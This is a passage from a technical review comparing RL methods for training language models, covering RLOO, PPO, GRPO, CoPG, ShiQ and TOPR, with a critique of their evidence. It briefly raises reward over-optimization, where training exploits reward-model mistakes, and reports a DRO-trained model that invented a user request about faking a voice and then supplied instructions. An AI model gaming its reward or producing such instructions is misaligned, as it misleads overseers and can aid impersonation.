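| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
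| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

RAFT samples several answers and trains the model to imitate the best one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on people's choices between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. The vanilla policy gradient is PPO with λ set to 1 and no clipping. It still treats each token as an action and trains a network to supply the baseline.

REINFORCE beat the vanilla policy gradient by at most three points, so treating the whole answer as one action requires one fewer network without reducing quality, but it isn't a large improvement in itself. Using four samples per prompt added another six to nine points but required generating more text. RLOO's lead over RAFT was small on HH with Llama, but RAFT was more sensitive to noise in the rewards. Adding random noise reduced its performance more than RLOO's, because noise can change which answer ranks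 highest and RAFT discards all the others.

The comparison with PPO is much less convincing. On HH with Llama, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, about a quarter the length of RLOO's. Asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model replied, "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury." The RLOO model gave much the same answer, then explained the cause and advised stretching gradually. GPT-4 judged which answer was more helpful, which put very short answers at a disadvantage. Length doesn't explain everything, since DPO's answers were the longest and still lost to RLOO's. But PPO's replies were so short that its training run may simply have gone wrong.

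The table gives another reason for doubt. The vanilla policy gradient beat PPO by 20 points on HH with Llama, which is nearly two thirds of RLOO's 32-point lead. The two methods differ only in λ and clipping, and according to the paper, clipping hardly matters. The training details don't include the λ used for this PPO run. With λ at 1, PPO should have done about as well as the vanilla policy gradient. The result therefore shows only that PPO can do badly with the wrong settings, not that it is the wrong tool for RLHF, as the paper concludes. The search over learning rates was also narrow, with two values for PPO and three for RLOO. All the methods ended up with the lowest value tried, so an even lower one might have suited PPO better. Ahmadian, who had expected REINFORCE to win, told the podcast TalkRL that the size of the gap was a surprise.

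No people judged the answers, and the paper leaves reward over-optimization to future work. That is a serious omission, because a method that is better at raising the reward model's score may also be quicker to exploit that model's mistakes.

### Adoption

Training without a critic has since become common, though mostly through GRPO. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its V3 model, avoiding a critic that would usually be as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 succeeded with GRPO. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, appeared in the same year as *Back to Basics*, so the change can't be credited to Ahmadian and colleagues alone.

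In the TalkRL interview, Ahmadian predicted that treating the answer as a single action would probably lag behind in mathematics and code, where a program can reward each equation or line. But GRPO, which computes one advantage per answer, became known for its results in mathematics.

There is less evidence about RLOO itself. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a 2024 post about RLOO by Hugging Face, which maintains widely used open-source machine learning tools. Hu and colleagues used OpenRLHF, an open-source training framework, to compare their own method with RLOO. Ahmadian said the findings would "for sure" affect training at Cohere but gave no details. Wolfe reports in the explanatory article *REINFORCE* that the maker of the coding tool Cursor uses the basic policy gradient with the whole answer as one action. So RLOO was available to developers by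 2024, but it is unclear how widely they use it now.

### Later comparisons

Hu and colleagues proposed REINFORCE++, a different way to do without a critic. It needs only one answer per prompt, and it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation of the entire batch. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way scored 46.7 on a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, against 46.8 with GRPO and 44.6 with RLOO, each using four samples per prompt. So comparing answers to the same prompt may not be essential. Hu and colleagues also argue that RLOO shares the bias that GRPO gets from dividing by a small group's standard deviation, but the RLOO formula in their paper has no such division. In a separate test, where models learned to solve mathematical problems by writing Python, a version of REINFORCE++ that samples several answers per prompt averaged 24.1%, against 22.6% for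 GRPO and 21.9% for PPO.

These gaps are far smaller than the one on HH with Llama. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) also reports a near-tie in a small test on arithmetic puzzles, where PPO scored 0.567 and GRPO scored 0.575.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team tested the claim about clipping at a larger scale in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025). They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using hundreds of thousands of hours of GPU time. When they used each batch for a single update, the basic policy gradient was the most stable method, with one correction for small differences between the probabilities computed by the generation software and the training software. When they split a batch into two or four successive updates, training collapsed early without clipping. Ahmadian and colleagues also made two updates per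 batch and saw no such collapse, but their runs lasted only a few hundred steps and their models were smaller and simpler in design.

The Qwen team left PPO out of its experiments because it had found reliable critics very hard to build. *GRPO-λ* (2025) points to one difficulty: the critic often starts as a copy of the reward model, which learned to score answers and not to predict what the current policy will earn. Newer methods have tried to repair the critic, and some report better results than GRPO. Wei and colleagues object that these comparisons usually cover a single batch size, and they show why this matters. They measure how closely an update points in the ideal direction, where 1 is a perfect match, and approximate it as

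c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here B is the number of samples in the batch, ν measures the noise, and c is the match that remains once the noise has averaged out. Using a critic lowers ν, but an imperfect critic also lowers c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 samples, the match is 0.57 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. The two are equal at 1,500 samples, and with 10,000 the match is 0.80 for PPO and 0.95 for GRPO.

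Their experiments, more than 1,200 training runs, broadly follow this pattern. On short mathematical problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO did better with batches of 1,024 answers or more than a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic. A version of PPO that relied on its critic only lightly led at small batch sizes and tied with GRPO at 256 and above. On long computer tasks with up to 64 turns, PPO led until the largest batch they tried, 2,048, where the methods tied. That last result rests on one training run per setting.

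This supports the advice in *Back to Basics* to keep λ close to 1, but not its general argument against PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues used batches of 256 for Pythia and 2,048 for Llama. At those sizes, Wei and colleagues found a tie on mathematics when PPO relied lightly on its critic. The settings differ, though, because Wei and colleagues gave their critic the correct answer and a worked solution, which aren't available in conversations with no single correct answer. After accounting for compute, they found that a critic is worth using when the budget allows only small batches. With larger batches, GRPO reaches similar results using less compute.

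## Contrastive Policy Gradient and ShiQ: learning from stored answers

REINFORCE and RLOO can use each answer for only one update, so the model has to keep writing new ones, which is slow and expensive. Developers often have plenty of stored answers from people, other models or earlier training runs. Learning from these answers is called off-policy training.

The textbook correction multiplies each answer's update by π(y)/μ(y), the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under whatever produced it. For text, this ratio is a product over all the tokens. If the policy gives every token a probability 5% higher than μ did, the ratio for a 100-token answer is 1.05^100, or about 131, and that answer can outweigh the rest of its batch. If every token is 5% less probable, the ratio is 0.006 and the answer hardly counts. PPO's clipping limits the effect of extreme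 ratios, but only for fairly recent answers. The correction also requires μ(y), which is unknown when a person wrote the answer.

### DPO and IPO

Direct alignment methods such as DPO and IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) train on stored answers without these ratios. They start from the best policy under a KL penalty, π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β), and solve for the reward:

R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

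Z is a sum over all possible answers, far too many to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Subtracting one answer's reward from another's therefore removes it. So any policy implies a lead z for the preferred answer y⁺ over the rejected answer y⁻:

z = β [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))]

DPO minimises −log(1/(1 + e^(−z))), which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. This loss keeps falling as the lead, z, grows. IPO minimises (1/2 − z)², which is lowest when the lead is exactly one half.

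Both losses depend only on the lead, so they can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls even more. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point this out for DPO in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. However, *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that neither a higher probability for the better answers nor a wider gap between better and worse ones necessarily improved performance.

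These methods also ignore how much better one answer scores than another. Suppose the reward is the share of unit tests (small automatic checks) that a program passes. If a program passes nine tests out of ten, DPO and IPO treat its win over a program that passes eight the same as its win over one that passes none.

### Contrastive Policy Gradient

Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, also compare two stored answers to the same prompt, but use their actual rewards. Pietquin co-wrote this paper and the two Cohere papers described below. The method, CoPG, works with the KL-adjusted reward:

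R_β(y) = R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

By the formula for R(y) above, the best policy gives every answer the same adjusted reward, β log Z. If two answers have different adjusted rewards, the policy isn't yet optimal. CoPG reduces the square of that difference, which, apart from a constant factor, means changing the policy in the direction

[R_β(y) − R_β(y′)] (∇ log π(y) − ∇ log π(y′))

Training makes the answer with the higher adjusted reward more probable relative to the other. As it does, that answer's KL deduction grows and the bracketed term shrinks to zero. If training overshoots, the term changes sign and the updates reverse direction.

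Flet-Berliac and colleagues prove that this has a single solution, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward, whatever the proportions of good and bad answers in the data. The proof requires the data and the reference model to have the same support, meaning that every answer possible under one is possible under the other. A real dataset never comes close to this, because it contains only a few of the enormous number of possible answers to each prompt. With only one pair for a prompt, the loss determines only the relative probability of those two answers. The theorem shows that CoPG has the right solution in principle, but how close training gets to it depends on how well the network generalises.

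With two answers from the current policy, CoPG's update is the same as RLOO's, up to a constant factor. So the RLOO formula also works on stored answers, which its original derivation did not show. That derivation relies on ∇ log π(y) averaging to zero, which holds only for the policy's own answers. On stored answers, a badly chosen baseline therefore changes the policy that training produces, and CoPG needs the average adjusted reward of the stored answers as its baseline.

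IPO is also a special case of CoPG, in which the preferred answer always gets a reward of 1/4 and the other −1/4, a fixed gap of 1/2. CoPG's bracket then becomes 1/2 − z, which gives IPO's update up to a constant.

### Tests on a bandit and on summaries

Flet-Berliac and colleagues first tried a three-armed bandit, a single choice among three options with fixed rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1. With β at 0.5 and a reference policy that picks each arm equally often, the best policy picks the arms with probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The data were 10,000 pairs of arms, with the worst arm making up about 80% and the best arm under 8%.

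For arms 1 and 3, the bracket starts at 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, since the policy starts equal to the reference. It falls by 0.5 for each point of difference between the two arms' log-probabilities, and reaches zero when the difference is 3. Arm 1 is then about 20 times as probable as arm 3, as in the best policy, which CoPG found.

Without a baseline, the ordinary policy gradient produced a worse policy than the one it started with. All the rewards were positive, so it mostly reinforced the most common arm in the data, which was also the worst. Using the policy's exact expected reward as a baseline helped, but training still settled on the wrong policy.

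IPO also converged to the wrong policy, because it learned from simulated choices between arms instead of from the rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, arm 1 beats arm 3 in 82% of comparisons, and for that pair alone IPO's loss is lowest at a log-probability difference of about 0.64, far below the correct value of 3. But much of this error comes from using the same β for both methods. With β near 0.1, IPO's target differences would be about 3.2 between arms 1 and 3 and 1.2 between arms 1 and 2, close to the correct 3 and 1.

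In the larger test, Llama2-7B learned to summarise Reddit posts from stored pairs of summaries. Flet-Berliac and colleagues trained a reward model on people's choices and treated its scores as the ground truth for both training and evaluation. Its scores matched people's choices on 72.8% of held-out comparisons. They tuned β for each method (0.06 for CoPG, 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for IPO) and scored summaries of 1,024 unseen posts every 100 steps. CoPG reached a higher reward than the other two, and did so sooner. IPO came second and DPO last.

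According to the paper, DPO should in theory maximise this reward, but it did poorly because the rankings contained limited information. The reward model always ranked the higher-scoring summary first, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model the weaker one sometimes wins, and how often it wins indicates how large the difference in quality is. DPO could not learn the size of that difference from these rankings, so the test favoured CoPG.

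The test left out methods that train on new answers, such as RLOO, so it can't show how much quality is lost by using stored ones. It also can't detect reward over-optimization, because its only measure of success is the reward score, which might itself be wrong. Flet-Berliac and colleagues acknowledge that CoPG assumes a reliable reward model and that only the KL penalty protects it from the reward model's errors. They also found that when β was too low, the reward dropped sharply while the loss on held-out data looked normal. A developer would notice this failure only by having the model generate answers, so even offline training requires generating some new answers as a check.

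*Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different problem, that stored answers vary in length. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so it tends to be larger in magnitude for longer answers. Supervised training usually averages over tokens, and the paper derives a way for direct alignment to do the same by dividing each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length. In the same summarization set-up, the averaged versions of DPO and IPO earned higher rewards than the originals at a given length over the first three quarters of training. Later they produced more summaries that ended in endless punctuation, a fault all the methods shared, and the final rewards were similar.

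### From KL regularization to ShiQ

CoPG scores only whole answers, so it can't use a reward that arrives partway through. ShiQ, short for Shifted-Q, applies Q-values to language models. Q-values can take such rewards into account because they estimate the reward still to come after each action. ShiQ draws on earlier work by Nino Vieillard, Pietquin and Matthieu Geist on KL regularization in reinforcement learning in general.

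In a 2020 analysis, they and other colleagues studied algorithms that penalise each new policy for moving away from the previous one, instead of from a fixed reference model. Each round multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(q/β), where q is the latest estimate of the Q-values. After many rounds the policy depends on the sum of all the estimates so far, so overestimates in one round and underestimates in another partly cancel. *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning*, from the same year, gets a similar effect by adding a scaled log-probability of the chosen action to the reward. ShiQ uses a related change of variables but keeps the reference model fixed, so it doesn't benefit from this averaging of errors.

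Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, write s for the text so far and a for the next token. The best Q-values then satisfy a Bellman equation, which relates the value of one step to the value of the next:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log Σ_a′ π_ref(a′ | s′) exp(q(s′, a′)/β)

Here s′ is the text with the new token added. The last term disappears when the answer ends and otherwise lies between the average and the maximum of the next Q-values. Suppose the reference model gives two next tokens equal probability and their Q-values are 1 and 0. The term is then 0.51 when β is 10, near the average, and 0.93 when β is 0.1, near the maximum.

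A language model already produces a number, called a logit, for every possible next token and turns these logits into probabilities. ShiQ uses the logits as Q-values, which requires three changes.

The first makes sampling simpler. The best policy is proportional to π_ref exp(q/β), so generating text would require running both the trained model and the reference model. Clavier and colleagues train the logits to match new values, q/β + log π_ref, so that the trained model produces the right probabilities on its own.

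The second concerns the starting point. If every reward were zero, the reference model would already be the best policy, and training should not change it. But adding the same number to all the logits at one position doesn't change the probabilities, so their overall level is arbitrary and generally violates the Bellman equation. Training would correct this level unnecessarily and could damage the policy. ShiQ therefore rewrites the equation in terms of the differences between the model's logits and the reference model's, and these differences are all zero at the start.

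The third change deals with rewards that come only at the end. An equation that links neighbouring tokens passes the reward back roughly one token per update, so it would take about 100 updates to reach the start of a 100-token answer. Adding up the equations from position t to the end cancels the terms in between:

β [v(s_t) − v_ref(s_t)] = R − β log(π(y_≥t)/π_ref(y_≥t))

Here v is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, and y_≥t is the answer from position t onward, given the text before it. ShiQ minimises the squared difference between the two sides at every position. It needs only one scored answer per prompt and no critic. The theory requires the same kind of support condition as CoPG.

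### ShiQ's results

Clavier and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on the HH dialogues, UltraFeedback (a collection of scored chat answers) and BFCL-V3 (a test of whether a model can call software functions correctly over several turns). They plot the rewards but don't list the values, so the table in this report gives only the direction of each difference.

| Benchmark | Test size | ShiQ against CoPG | ShiQ against DPO |
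|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 128 prompts | Similar reward and KL divergence | Higher reward |
| UltraFeedback | 128 prompts | Similar reward | Similar reward, much lower KL divergence |
| BFCL-V3 | 40 samples | Higher reward | Higher reward |

In ordinary conversation, then, ShiQ is no better than CoPG, though it needs only single answers, whereas CoPG needs pairs. Its one win over CoPG comes from a test with only 40 samples. If each were scored as right or wrong, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about eight percentage points.

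A simpler version of ShiQ, with one equation per answer on HH and one per turn on BFCL-V3, did as well as the full method on both, so that win does not depend on having an equation for every token. ShiQ probably did better on BFCL-V3 because it matched each reward to its turn, while CoPG and DPO compared whole conversations. The other changes in ShiQ mattered more than the per-token equations. On HH, leaving out the better starting point reduced the reward, and without the third change the model did not learn well from a reward at the end.

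Reward models, not human judges, produced the HH and UltraFeedback scores. In the published samples for one HH prompt, the models trained with ShiQ, CoPG, DPO and DRO (Direct Reward Optimization, another off-policy method) all wrote the user's next lines as well as their own. The DRO model eventually wrote a line in which the user asked again for help with faking a voice, and then gave instructions.

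### Rival methods

Le Roux and colleagues propose a different solution, TOPR. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on stored solutions to school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed into unusable text, because it can lower the log-probability of a wrong answer without limit. TOPR imitates correct answers at full strength but multiplies the update for a wrong answer by π(y)/μ(y), capped at 1, so the update shrinks as the answer becomes unlikely. It clearly beat PPO and DPO without a KL penalty. Le Roux and colleagues left CoPG out of the comparison, arguing that it resembles DPO and IPO.

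Their results also qualify the case against probability ratios. Uncapped ratios did as well as TOPR under the default settings, which limited the size of each gradient. The uncapped version damaged the model only when the experimenters loosened that limit and raised the share of wrong answers to 60%.

They agree with Flet-Berliac and colleagues that the baseline matters off-policy, but disagree on which one to use. Subtracting the average reward gives correct and wrong answers equal total weight, however many there are of each. TOPR performed best when correct answers had only 10–20% of the weight. The theorem for CoPG still stands, since TOPR optimizes a different objective, but the theoretically correct baseline may not give the best results from limited data.

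*Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same fact as CoPG, that under the best policy every answer has an adjusted reward of β log Z. CoPG removes this unknown by comparing two answers, and ShiQ computes it from the logits. Cohen and colleagues estimate it before training, from 800 answers the reference model writes to each prompt. On programming contests, their method solved more problems than PPO when each model had ten attempts. With one attempt, PPO solved 8.4% and their method solved 6.3%, even though half of their method's training data were stored solutions. Training was 85% faster, mainly because the machines that generated answers needed new copies of the model less often.

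These experiments support the finding about ShiQ's simpler version. With a squared loss, adding targets at earlier tokens made no substantial difference when they came from the same final reward. Adding new information did help; it was obtained by having the reference model finish partial answers many times and counting how often the result was correct. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, likewise uses logits as Q-values with a single equation for the whole answer.

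None of these papers compares its method directly with CoPG or ShiQ, and their results come from different models and tasks. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* warns that developers usually test such algorithms with different training recipes, making it unclear which design choice matters. The strongest evidence for CoPG and ShiQ comes from comparisons with DPO when numerical rewards are available, and there is little evidence that either beats the newer off-policy methods.
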